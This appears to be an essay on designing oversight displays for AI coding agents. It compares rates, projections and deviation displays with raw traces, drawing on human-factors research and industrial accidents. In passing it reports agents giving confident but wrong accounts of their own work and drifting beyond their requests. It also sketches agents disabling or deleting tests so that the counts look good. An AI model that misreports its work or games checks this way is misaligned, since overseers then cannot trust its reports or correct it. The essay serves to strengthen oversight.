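# Derived Quantities and Raw State in Displays for Overseeing AI Agents

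## Snapshots, changes and the work of overseeing an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by using tools. It reads files, runs commands, edits code, looks at the results and decides what to do next. The agent's overseer is the person who watches or reviews this work and can stop, correct or reject it. Overseers work through displays, such as a scrolling terminal, a dashboard or a page of altered code. Most of these show either the current state or a record of everything that has happened, so the overseer has to work out what changed in the last half hour, how fast, and whether anyone expected it. A display could show these things directly, and the hard part of designing one is deciding when it should.

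*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, defines human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while they run, to reduce risk sufficiently. A display mostly supports monitoring. It helps with intervention only if the overseer notices a problem early enough to prevent some of the harm.

### Runs and traces

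A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish. The model receives the task and either calls tools or gives a final answer. If it calls tools, their results are added to its input and the loop repeats. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On average, a single developer request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) describes the same pattern in 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026, in which people write rarely and each message starts a long stretch of the agent working alone.

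The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results during a run. Claude Code and Codex both keep one by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, it holds the user's messages, the text the agent showed, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Each event has a timestamp, and each model call has a count of tokens, the units in which models read and write (one is about three quarters of an English word). A display can compute rates from these timestamps and counts. Both products encrypt the text of the model's reasoning, so even the rawest available record is incomplete.

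Most runs are too short to need a trend line. The median request in the TraceLab data, which end in June 2026, took 38 seconds. But one in ten took longer than 6.4 minutes, and one in a hundred took longer than about 44 minutes. These are the runs in which an overseer leaves, comes back and has to catch up.

### When overseers look, and what they look at

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data Society, separates real-time monitoring, which happens while the agent works, from post-hoc auditing, which reconstructs what it did afterwards. When designing a display, it helps to add a third case between these, in which the overseer starts a run, does something else for twenty minutes, and returns to find the agent still working or waiting for an answer. Someone watching live wants to know whether something is going wrong now, someone returning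 wants to know what happened while they were away, and a reviewer has to decide whether to accept the work.

The best direct evidence of how often each occasion arises is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026), an interview study of how 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same large technology company, supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched live. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it appeared, and those who looked at logs mostly glanced at them. They noticed trouble indirectly, when the agent had been running for an unusually long time or the conversation had gone through an unusual number of turns. One developer had learned that after thirty minutes or an hour an agent tends to start doing things nobody asked for. When developers caught a problem halfway, redirecting the agent often failed,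 and one described stopping it, rewriting the prompt and starting over.

They discussed review after the fact more than any other form of oversight. They opened the finished code in a diff tool, which shows the old and new versions of a file side by side and marks the lines that differ, and reviewed it as they would a colleague's work. One read and approved every line. Others took shortcuts. They took passing tests to mean the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had followed the plan they had agreed on.

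These developers already use derived information. A diff is computed from two versions of a file, and a developer who thinks "this is taking too long" is mentally comparing the elapsed time with an expectation. The developers rarely watched agents live, but that may change. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their participants skipped live watching because they handed over small tasks that finished quickly, and they call for studies of longer and more complex work. Their interviews also date from July and August 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

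In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once, most often three (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). The developers often missed updates when they turned away from their screens, even briefly. Some came back to find that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question. One had forgotten what they told the first agent by the time they returned to its window. Developers also commonly stepped in when an agent was slow. For example, they checked on a deployment that they expected to finish within three minutes when it was still running after ten.

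### Why nobody just reads everything

Agents write faster than people read. Long and colleagues give rates of 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second for coding agents and about 5.3 for an adult reader. Both figures are worth tracing to their sources, because people often repeat such figures without the conditions they depend on.

The reading speed comes from Brysbaert (2024), *How many words do we read per minute?*, a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants (first published in 2019). It estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 317 tokens per minute, or 5.3 per second. The output speeds are the medians that Zhu and colleagues measured, 33.9 tokens per second for Codex and 46.8 for Claude. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the agents write six to nine times as fast as an adult reads.

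That overstates the gap somewhat, because the measurement covers only the time the model spends generating and counts hidden reasoning that no overseer can read. Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for tools. Dividing all the output tokens in the TraceLab data by all the hours the agents spent responding gives about 19 tokens per second, which is still three and a half times reading speed. But this figure leaves out tool results, which are also part of the trace. The median step produced 214 output tokens and took in 875 new input tokens, including tool results.

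An overseer who waits until the end still has as much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At Brysbaert's rate, reading the log to check that one answer would take half an hour.

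Nobody reads at that rate when looking for something specific, and much of a trace is file contents that an overseer can safely skip. The speed gap shows that overseers must select what to read, but not whether a computed number, a search box or a well-chosen excerpt would best help them do it.

### What a state display contains

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a draft standard in which agents send short messages about their condition to a server, which passes them on to dashboards. Its reference dashboard, which shows twelve imaginary agents, is a good example of an ordinary status display. A strip across the top has one coloured segment per agent, followed by counts. The table below it lists the agents most in need of attention first and gives each agent's lifecycle state (idle, busy, paused and so on), health, task, place in any shared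 conversation, and time since its last "heartbeat", the periodic signal that it is still running. Another panel shows which agent has the floor in the shared conversation, and a stream lists the newest events.

The description doesn't mention rates or trends. Agents can optionally include token counts, costs and an error rate in their heartbeats, but the reference dashboard doesn't plot them.

Still, the display includes some derived quantities. One is the age of a heartbeat, which is calculated by subtraction. The server also works out two states by comparing what has happened with what should have happened by now. Agents may not report these states about themselves, because a program that has stopped running can't report that it has stopped. If nothing arrives from an agent for two and a half times its declared heartbeat interval, the server marks it "unreachable", so an agent with a 10-second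 interval has 25 seconds. If an agent keeps sending heartbeats but its counter of completed work doesn't change for too long, the server can mark it "stalled".

The counter goes up whenever the agent completes a step of work, such as a model call or a tool call. It therefore keeps rising even when the agent tries the same ineffective fix forty times.

### One run, two snapshots

Suppose an agent has to make 50 automated tests pass on a budget of 1,000,000 tokens. At 10:00 it has used 200,000 tokens and 40 tests pass. At 10:30 it has used 500,000 tokens and 41 tests pass.

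Those values, shown as the system captured them, are *raw state*, and the raw state at one moment is a *snapshot*. The 10:30 snapshot looks healthy, with half the budget left and only nine tests remaining. The dashboard above would probably show this agent as busy, healthy and working, with a heartbeat a few seconds old.

Anything computed from raw state is a *derived quantity*. The simplest is the *delta*, the difference between two snapshots. In this example, the deltas are 300,000 tokens and one test. A *rate* is a delta divided by the elapsed time or by some other resource. The rates here are 10,000 tokens per minute, one test per 30 minutes and, dividing one delta by the other, 300,000 tokens per test. A *projection* extends a rate into the future.

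| | 10:00 | 10:30 | Delta | Rate | If the rate holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used, of 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | +300,000 | 10,000 per minute | Budget ends at 11:20 |
| Tests passing, of 50 | 40 | 41 | +1 | 1 per 30 minutes | Last test passes at 15:00 |

At this pace, the remaining 500,000 tokens will last 50 minutes, but the remaining nine tests will take 270 minutes. The agent will run out of budget with 42 tests passing. Finishing all nine would take 2.7 million tokens, more than five times what it has left. The overseer can work this out from four numbers that were already on the screen, but only by remembering the first two.

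The token projection is fairly reliable, at least if the agent keeps working the way it has been, but the test projection is based on a single event. If the 41st test had passed at 10:31 instead, the measured rate would have been zero and there would be no projected finishing time. Tests also differ in difficulty, and one repair can make several pass at once. The warning is still more reliable than the finishing time, because four tests would have had to start passing in that half hour for the projected finish to come before the budget ran out.

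Two more terms depend on information that the snapshots don't contain. A *trend* is the direction and steepness of a quantity over a stated window of time, and the choice of window can change the result. Suppose a reading at 10:20 had shown 300,000 tokens. The agent would then have used 20,000 tokens per minute over the last ten minutes, and at that rate the budget would run out at 10:55 instead of 11:20, though both times are calculated correctly.

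A *deviation* is the difference between an observed value and the value expected at that point, so someone must first have an expectation. If 41 tests have passed by 10:30 and the plan was for 45, the run is four behind. But it may be on schedule if the overseer knew that the last ten tests were difficult and expected them to take longer.

### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

Langer and colleagues list situation awareness among the human factors that oversight depends on. The term comes from research on pilots and other operators of complex machinery. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account in the 1990s, dividing situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together in light of one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

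In the example, an overseer at the first level knows that the agent has used 500,000 tokens and that 41 tests pass. At the second level, they understand that the agent is still using tokens but no longer making progress. At the third, they foresee that the agent will use up its budget by 11:20 without finishing the job. A display of raw state supports only the first level, so the overseer has to reach the other two through memory and mental arithmetic. Adding rates and projections to the display reduces how much they have to remember and calculate.

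A derived quantity such as "300,000 tokens per test" takes over less of the overseer's work than it may seem. It is a symptom, and the overseer still has to read the trace to find out whether the agent is going in circles, is halfway through a large and sensible rewrite, or has hit a broken test. Each of these calls for a different intervention.

### Arithmetic and summaries

Some displays condense a run differently, by having a language model summarize it. The summary is also a derived quantity in the broad sense, since the model computes it from the trace, but it fails in different ways.

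A rate can mislead because a timestamp is wrong, the window is badly chosen or the pace is about to change. An overseer can check for all of these by looking at the inputs and repeating the division. A summary can leave out the step that mattered, describe a repair that never happened or oversimplify the reasons for a decision. The overseer can't find these errors by calculation, only by reading the trace, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

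The risk is greatest when the agent describes its own work. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that what an agent said it was doing did not always match what it did. One estimated that about 10 percent of the explanations were wrong and said the agent sounded confident throughout. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's account of its steps can be incomplete or false in ways that are hard to detect, and call it a poor substitute for an auditable record. A display that mixes calculated statements with model-generated ones should therefore label each kind.

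### Three answers

There are three positions on what to put in front of the overseer.

One approach is to show derived quantities, such as the difference between two snapshots. A computer can calculate this easily, whereas people are bad at noticing changes between two views, especially after looking away (psychologists call this change blindness). Passi and Singh similarly argue that a scrolling log is easy to build but does little to help anyone recognize a failure. They want displays to be designed around what a person needs to notice in order to act.

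A display can also show raw state. Every derived quantity reflects someone's guess about what will matter and leaves out everything else. Passi and Singh describe an agent in a biology laboratory that had to compare the movement of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent's averages fell within the permitted margin. The researchers found only by going through its steps that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. A deviation display would not have revealed the problem, because the number it tracked did not deviate.

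The last option is to show both the derived quantity and the trace, with the quantity pointing to the place in the trace where the overseer should look. Long and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing a dashboard with 16 developers. With the dashboard, which came with planning and logging tools, developers completed tickets at a 63 percent higher rate and reported less effort in keeping track. Their sense of control and of success in redirecting agents did not improve significantly. Developers could see that an agent needed attention without knowing what to do about it, so Long and colleagues recommend a short path from the overview back to the code and the evidence.

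I find it hard to object to that as a principle, but showing both has its own costs.

Derived quantities and raw state compete for screen space and attention, and a link back to the evidence helps only people who follow it. One participant in the test by Long and colleagues described "a tendency to just keep going forward" when the dashboard showed the plan, asking fewer follow-up questions and inspecting the agent's work less deeply.

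## What people miss when they must work out changes themselves

Designers should reserve derived quantities for the changes that overseers would otherwise miss. Asking overseers to identify those changes is not very useful, because people are poor judges of what they fail to notice. Experiments, accidents, and the makeshift aids that operators build for themselves are better guides.

### Changes that nobody sees happen

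St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, describe the usual laboratory test of change blindness. People see two pictures that are identical except for one prominent element, with a blank screen between them. Even a short blank makes the difference slow and laborious to find. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, describe a version done on the street. An experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions, two men carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind the door. Most pedestrians didn't notice.

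The blank screen and the door both hide the moment of change, when a flicker or movement would ordinarily draw the eye. Someone who missed that moment has to scan the display, recall how it looked before, match each object to its earlier counterpart, and compare the two. According to St. John and Smallman, recall is a weak point because people retain little of a scene beyond what their current task requires. Matching is also hard when several objects look alike and have moved. A dashboard that lists the most urgent agents first, like the one Gosmar and colleagues built, makes matching harder because the row an overseer remembers may now belong to a different agent.

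DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, tested people on tasks from naval command, where operators search a tactical display while also talking and working the controls. Participants had to pick which of eight objects of interest on the display had changed. They needed two or more selections on nearly a third of the trials. On 15 percent of the trials, they made three wrong selections, after which they did no better than random guessing. Their first selections were still far better than chance, since a random pick would be wrong seven times out of eight. But a display with eight objects is small, and participants knew that one had changed, whereas an overseer returning to a run doesn't know whether anything has.

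People miss more when they have to decide for themselves that something happened. In laboratory versions of air warfare monitoring, they watch aircraft on a map and report significant changes, such as an aircraft leaving its air lane, speeding up or turning towards friendly ships. St. John and Smallman report that people with only the map missed as many as 48 percent of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, and still missed 30 percent without an interruption. Watching continuously eliminated little more than a third of the misses in these tests, so telling overseers to do the same would probably leave most misses in place.

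The percentages won't apply to AI agents. A map full of similar moving symbols is harder to scan than a dashboard where each agent has a name and a written status. But an overseer may be away for twenty minutes instead of two, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. The mechanism probably does apply, because an overseer who returns to a page of current values also has to compare them with what they remember.

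Even an overseer with a perfect memory can't find some changes this way. Suppose an agent disables a failing test, gets the whole suite to pass, and then enables the test again. Snapshots from before and after would show the same test file, so a delta between them would be zero. The overseer needs the trace, or a change log that recorded both edits as they happened.

### Faith in live displays

People mostly don't know that they miss so many changes, which psychologists call "change blindness blindness". In Smallman and St. John's naval studies, participants overestimated how many changes they would spot and underestimated how much they would gain from Change History Explicit, a tool that listed the changes for them.

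Smallman and St. John explain this with a theory they call naive realism, the "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays". They trace this faith to ordinary visual experience. The brain samples a small part of a scene and fills in the rest with assumptions, but people don't notice this, and seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete. Designers and users who don't know how vision works conclude that a display need only reproduce the situation faithfully for the viewer to take it all in.

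The theory came out of work on how to draw ships and aircraft on naval displays. Users were consistently worse at identifying objects from miniature three-dimensional models than from abstract military symbols, partly because realistic aircraft look alike. Yet they liked the models and had expected to do better with them. A display can also be realistic about time. Smallman and St. John give the example of a gauge that shows its current value instead of a graph of its history. They also tested an instant replay, which let people watch the missed period again at high speed. People who had it performed worse than people with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones, although many participants and professional colleagues had predicted that it would help.

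A scrolling terminal is realistic in this sense because it shows the agent's actions in order and at the pace they happen. A recording that an overseer plays back later is realistic in the same way. If the theory is right, overseers will like both, but a designer will learn little from their approval about what they notice.

Several experiments suggest that the displays people prefer are not always the ones they perform best with. But these experiments come largely from one research group, which studied map displays for the US Navy and designed some of the displays that did better. The theory's explanation for people's preferences is more speculative than the evidence that they have them. People might favour live displays simply because they are used to them. The practical advice for designers is the same whichever explanation is right.

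### Homemade deltas

Some operators learn that they can't rely on memory and build their own aids. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, collected examples from earlier research and from their own interviews at a refinery, a chemical plant and four sites with experts on military drones. Researchers had seen nuclear plant operators print control screens and write down values by hand to reconstruct what had happened over time. Experts in process control added miniature trend graphs to their plant diagrams or built extra screens that showed only trend graphs. Drone operators circled the important numbers on their screens and noted the starting values to compare with later ones.

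Each of these is a derived quantity that the display lacked. Operators write a starting value in the margin so they can subtract it from a later one, and they print a screen so they can compare it with a later one. Someone designing a display for agents could start by watching what overseers write down before they leave their desks. If they copy out the token count, the display should show tokens used since they left. If they keep a list of what they asked each agent to do, the display should show the request beside the run.

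Workarounds can also cause problems. Smallman and Cook point out that the extra graphs clutter the diagrams, and that the extra screens give operators more to keep track of. Workarounds also reveal only some of what people miss. An operator writes down a starting value only if they already suspect that it matters and that they will forget it, so they won't make a note to guard against a change they are confident they would see.

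### Misjudging a total

People also draw the wrong conclusion from changes that are in plain view. The best-studied case involves a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates, and the flows that fill and drain it. Water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and the drain are its inflow and outflow. If S is the stock at the end of a minute, and I and O are the amounts that flowed in and out during that minute, then

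S(now) = S(a minute ago) + I − O

The stock rises whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow, even while the inflow is falling.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students in a course at the MIT Sloan School of Management a graph with separate lines for the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute over half an hour. All the students had studied calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Almost all could read the graph, with 96 percent finding the minute when the most people entered and 95 percent the minute when the most left. But only 44 percent correctly identified when the store was fullest, and only 31 percent when it was emptiest.

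Neither question requires arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, when the lines cross, so the store is fullest then. After that more people leave than enter, and the area between the lines is twice as large as it was before the crossing, so the store is emptiest at the end. Twelve members of the school's support staff looked at the two areas, and all of them picked the larger one. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when the gap between the flows was widest. Asked when the store was fullest, 29 percent chose minute 8, when entries exceeded departures by the most, although the store kept filling for another five minutes. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total has the same shape as the flow that feeds it.

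Perhaps the graph was too crowded, or the students didn't care. Cronin and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations one at a time.

| Version of the task | Students | Fullest moment correct | Emptiest moment correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, 30 minutes | 173, MIT | 44% | 31% |
| Line graph, 12 minutes | 63, MIT | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph, 12 minutes | 64, MIT | 69% | 55% |
| Table of numbers, 12 minutes | 78, MIT | 54% | 45% |
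| Sentences, 12 minutes | 59, MIT | 47% | 42% |
| Bathtub, cars or store | 47, Carnegie Mellon | 28% | 26% |
| Free to leave once correct (first attempt) | 32, George Mason | 16% | 13% |

The rows are comparable only within one university. Results look better with the bar graph than with the line graph, but the differences could be chance (p = 0.07 and 0.16). Describing water in a tub instead of shoppers didn't help, and neither did the chance to leave an hour-long session early. Students offered the early exit learned which answers were wrong and could try again, but about a fifth still hadn't found the right ones after six attempts.

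In an exercise meant as a warm-up, 37 students had to work out how many people were in a store after each of the first five minutes. The store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. They gave the change each minute rather than the total.

These were students doing short exercises on paper, and someone who manages the same stock every day may do better. But the students made the same errors across so many variations of the exercises that a designer should expect some overseers to make them too. Suppose a team's agents submit twelve code changes an hour for review and people approve six. If the agents slow down to eight an hour, the backlog still grows by two an hour, but a graph of submissions slopes downwards, which looks like relief for the reviewers. A display that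 plots only the two rates calculates those for the overseer but leaves them to work out the backlog, which is the step people get wrong. The display should show the backlog if the overseer's decision depends on it.

### The tower at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that operators had overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only five feet near the bottom and was badly calibrated. Once the liquid rose above that range, the reading drifted slowly down while the real level climbed.

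| Time | Gauge reading | Height the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator at the control board had seen 97 percent when he restarted the flow that morning. He noticed the decline and thought it was normal for a tower heating up. Two other safeguards might have revealed his mistake, but a separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the glass window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for several years.

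The flow readings contradicted the level gauge. At 10:10 a.m. pumps were sending 20,000 barrels a day into the tower, and the control system showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving through the main outlet at the bottom, although the valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. The operator could have compared the two figures, but they were on different screens. The system didn't calculate a material balance, which is the inflow minus the outflow added up over time, and the startup procedure didn't require one or explain how to calculate it.

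Simple arithmetic with the figures on the screens, including the false one, shows that the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour. At that rate, nearly 1,900 barrels would have accumulated by 12:59 p.m., when liquid began to leave through that outlet. The operator expected some drop in level as the liquid filled pipes and other equipment, but it is hard to see how that could explain a falling gauge after almost three hours of net inflow. Displaying the balance of inflow and outflow would have made the contradiction visible. The operator would still have had to work out which instrument was wrong, but he would have had a reason to check.

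A trend line for the level gauge would have made matters worse. Between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. the reading fell from 97 to 79 percent, an average of six points an hour, so the line would have moved away from the danger zone and supported what the operator already believed. A trend calculated from a faulty instrument is also faulty. The balance could expose the fault because it didn't use the level gauge.

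At 1:02 p.m. the flow out of the tower caught up with the flow in, and two minutes later it had reached 27,500 barrels a day, well above the inflow. A display of the net flow would then have correctly shown that the tower was emptying. But the tower already held far too much liquid, which was expanding as it heated. The liquid spilled over the top at 1:14 p.m., and the vapour cloud exploded six minutes later. An overseer who judged the tower by its net flow at 1:04 would have made the same mistake as the students with the department store, because only the running total since the start would have shown how full the tower was.

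One more number might not have prevented the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also blames fatigue, poor training, and the absence of an experienced supervisor after 10:47 a.m. One person was running three units and a startup. A different high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 that morning, and operators were used to filling the tower past the point that set it off. The day shift had taken over a partly filled unit and a logbook entry that read "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." An operator in that position might have overlooked a material balance too. But the same omission had contributed to an earlier accident, a 1994 explosion and fire at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales. The control system there had no material balance and no overview of the whole process. The British safety regulator recommended adding an overview and, where appropriate, balance summaries.

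Some counts in software have to add up. Suppose an agent's project has 50 tests, of which 41 pass and nine fail, and an hour later only four fail. A graph of failing tests would look excellent. If the agent had fixed the other five, 46 tests would now pass. If the display shows 42, four tests are missing from the count, and the overseer should find out whether the agent deleted them. Checks like this take little computation, and they are most useful when the counts come from different sources, such as the agent's own report and a separate run of the test suite.

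### How often someone has to look

A balance helps only if someone looks at it in time, and there is a standard calculation for how often they need to look. *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller* (Senders, 1964) starts from the fact that a person's eyes can rest on only one place at a time, so anyone watching several instruments has to sample them in turn. Its derivation, reprinted in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), uses a theorem from communications engineering. Any varying quantity can be broken down into waves of different speeds. If the fastest wave completes W cycles per minute, 2W evenly spaced samples per minute are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. Roughly speaking, an observer needs one look for each rise and one for each fall.

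*A note on the sampling theorem* (Fogel, 1955) extended the theorem to observers who see the rate of change as well as the value. Each look then provides two pieces of information, so W looks per minute are enough.

To turn this into a number of agents, let *d* be the length of a look in minutes. One person can cover

N = 1 / (2W × d) agents from values alone, or N = 1 / (W × d) from values and rates.

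Suppose the fastest swing in an agent's progress takes ten minutes to go up and come down again, so that W is 0.1 cycles per minute, and each look takes 20 seconds. If a look shows only the current value, one person must check each agent every five minutes and can cover 15 agents. If it also shows the rate of change, checking every ten minutes is enough, and the same person can cover 30.

Fogel was thinking of displays on which operators can perceive the rate directly, as they can from a moving pointer. A number on an agent dashboard barely changes in 20 seconds if its fastest cycle takes ten minutes, so the display has to calculate and show the rate. This is a good argument for showing rates if they are quick to read. In Senders's model, a look lasts longer when there is more to take in. If the added rate stretched each look from 20 seconds to 40, the overseer could again monitor only 15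 agents.

Neither figure works as a staffing plan, because checking fifteen agents for 20 seconds each takes the whole five minutes and leaves no time to read a trace or stop an agent. If one agent needs five minutes of attention, all the others miss a check. Agents also won't need attention in turn. Senders and colleagues treat the observer as a single server, with sources of information queuing for attention. When two sources need attention at once, one has to wait, and the observer may miss what happens meanwhile. They also allow for forgetting, which makes an observer less certain about an instrument even when its reading hasn't changed.

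An overseer cannot meet the assumptions of the sampling theorem. The theorem reconstructs a curve using samples from before and after each moment, but an overseer deciding whether to stop an agent has only the earlier ones. It also assumes that nothing changes faster than a fixed limit, W. Deleting a database is a sudden step, and no practical rate of checking guarantees catching it in time, so an action like that needs an alarm or an approval request. Many runs also end too quickly for the calculation to be meaningful.

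The rule is too strict in one respect. An overseer seldom needs to reconstruct the whole curve and usually wants to know only whether a value has crossed a limit, a task Senders and colleagues call check-reading. The overseer can safely wait longer before checking again on an agent that has used 5 percent of its budget than on one that has used 90 percent.

Real observers follow the rule only loosely. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reviews the early experiments. In the first, five students practised with four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and their glances at each dial increased with its speed at close to the predicted rate. In later experiments with six dials, glances still increased almost linearly with speed, but only about a quarter as steeply. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial version with 86 university students and a modern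 eye tracker, asking the students to press a key whenever any pointer crossed a marked line.

By Senders's rule, the students needed to look at the six dials a total of 2.4 times per second if they read only the values, or 1.2 times if they could also read the speed of the pointers. They looked about twice per second, going by the averages that Eisma and colleagues report, but divided their looks badly among the dials. The slowest dial needed a look about every 17 seconds and got one every four or five. The fastest needed almost one a second and got about half that. Although the students looked nearly often enough in total, even for reading values alone, they caught only about half of the crossings, and only 31 percent on the slowest dial. A key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, a precision that an overseer of agents rarely needs.

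The students did adjust to what they saw. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They were also more likely to look at pointers that were moving fast. When the fast dials were in the middle of the screen, the students divided their glances more as the theorem recommends and caught 53 percent of crossings, compared with 48 percent when the fast dials were at the edges. All six dials were on one screen, so the students could presumably see in their peripheral vision which ones were moving. An overseer with a separate terminal window for each agent doesn't get that cue until they open the window.

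## Showing how far a run departs from what was expected

The dials that Eisma and colleagues used had a fixed line for the pointers to cross. Most gauges and dashboards also mark fixed limits, but a reading can be well within its limits and still be wrong for the circumstances. An agent that has used 300,000 of its 1,000,000 tokens is nowhere near its limit, but something has probably gone wrong if its task was to correct a spelling mistake. To show this, a display needs the value expected at that moment. Engineers can calculate expected values for an aircraft engine, and in the early 1990s NASA published three experiments on displays that used such values.

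### How a deviation display works

*A Simulation Evaluation of the Engine Monitoring and Control System Display* (Abbott, 1990) describes the usual engine display as a set of gauges, each showing the data from one sensor. Each scale covers every physically possible value, with coloured marks at the caution and warning limits. Pilots have to compare the pointer with the marks on five or more gauges per engine. The display doesn't show when an engine is working badly but still within its limits, which Abbott calls a degraded condition. Pilots have to recognise this from experience, or look up the right value if they have a table.

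Abbott's alternative, E-MACS, uses a model to predict each reading for a healthy engine. For most readings, the model is a cubic equation that Abbott fitted to data from a simulated engine. The display subtracts the prediction from the actual reading and draws the difference as a column that extends up or down from a centre line. A longer column indicates a worse problem. The column is green for differences up to 10 percent, yellow from 10 to 15 percent, and red beyond that. The actual reading appears as a number beside the column.

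Suppose the model expects exhaust gas at 420°C and the sensor reads 495°C. For the engine in Abbott's study, anything below 535°C counted as normal, so an ordinary gauge would show nothing unusual. But the 75-degree difference is 18 percent of the expected value, enough to turn the column red. When the engine runs as expected, the columns are nearly flat, and a pilot only has to notice whether one sticks out. According to earlier research that Abbott cites, people spot an abnormal column just as quickly when there are more columns.

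A display that showed only deviations would not warn pilots when an engine runs exactly as the model predicts but at a very high power they may use only for a limited time. Abbott therefore made the column grow as a reading approached a conventional limit, even if the reading matched the prediction. A display for agents also needs to show when a run is approaching a limit, because an agent can spend tokens exactly as expected and still have only 2 percent of its budget left.

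### Sixteen pilots and four kinds of fault

Abbott compared the display with a conventional one, modelled on the display in Boeing's 757 and 767. The tests took place in a flight simulator with 16 pilots, ten from the US Air Force, five from NASA and one from an airline. The pilots memorised the engine's limits and practised for about two hours. Each pilot then did two takeoffs and two in-flight tasks with each display. One takeoff and one in-flight task included a fault, which made 32 faults per display.

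The pilots only had to set the power and watch the engines. They saw the displays for two to four seconds at a time, because three other pilots had looked at them for about that long while flying.

Pilots detected all 32 faults with the deviation display, but only 18 with the conventional display, or 56 percent (Abbott gives 57). There were four kinds of fault: exhaust gas that was too hot, a compressor turning too fast, oil that was too hot, and a pressure sensor that read too high.

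The faulty pressure sensor accounts for eight of the 14 misses. It made both engines seem more powerful than they were. Abbott modelled this fault on the January 1982 accident in which an Air Florida airliner hit a bridge in Washington. No pilot noticed it on the conventional display. Comparing the two engines there wouldn't have helped, because both readings were wrong. E-MACS provided an independent check by using a model to estimate the thrust the pilot had asked for and displaying it beside the thrust the engine seemed to be producing. A material balance would have provided the same kind of check at Texas City. Without this fault, the conventional display's score rises to 18 out of 24, or 75 percent.

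Unlike a real airliner, the simulator also had no separate alerting system. In four of the 14 misses, a reading had gone outside its limits, so an alarm might have caught them. If it had caught all four, the conventional display would have scored 69 percent. The other ten misses were degraded conditions, which the alerting systems of the time didn't detect, so the missing alarms don't fully explain the deviation display's advantage.

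The perfect score is less informative than it looks because the pilots had nothing else to do and knew that faults were coming. Abbott also doesn't report how often they raised false alarms on flights without a fault, and a display that made every engine look faulty would score 100 percent too.

### Noticing a fault and identifying it

Summers (1993) ran a more realistic test in *Evaluation of Advanced Displays for Engine Monitoring and Control*. Twelve pilots flew a simulated three-engine airliner by hand, with a working alert system, and faced eight different faults with each of three displays. One display was conventional, and another had Abbott's deviation columns. The third, called display by exception, hid most of the engine readings until one differed from its prediction by more than 10 percent. It then showed all the readings for that engine on ordinary scales, with a green mark at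 each expected value.

| Display | Faults missed, of 96 | Faults noticed but misidentified or mishandled | Trials in which the pilot shut down the wrong engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation columns | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Display by exception | 0 | 6 | 1 |

With alerts available, pilots caught 90 percent of the faults on the conventional display. All ten misses involved faults that had no alert, and five of the misses were of a slow loss of oil that required no action. The new displays still had a clear advantage in some cases, such as when exhaust gas began to overheat early in the takeoff run. With the conventional display, four pilots abandoned the takeoff at about 130 knots, and the rest either didn't notice the problem before lifting off or waited until they were airborne to act. With either of the new displays, pilots abandoned the takeoff at a much lower speed.

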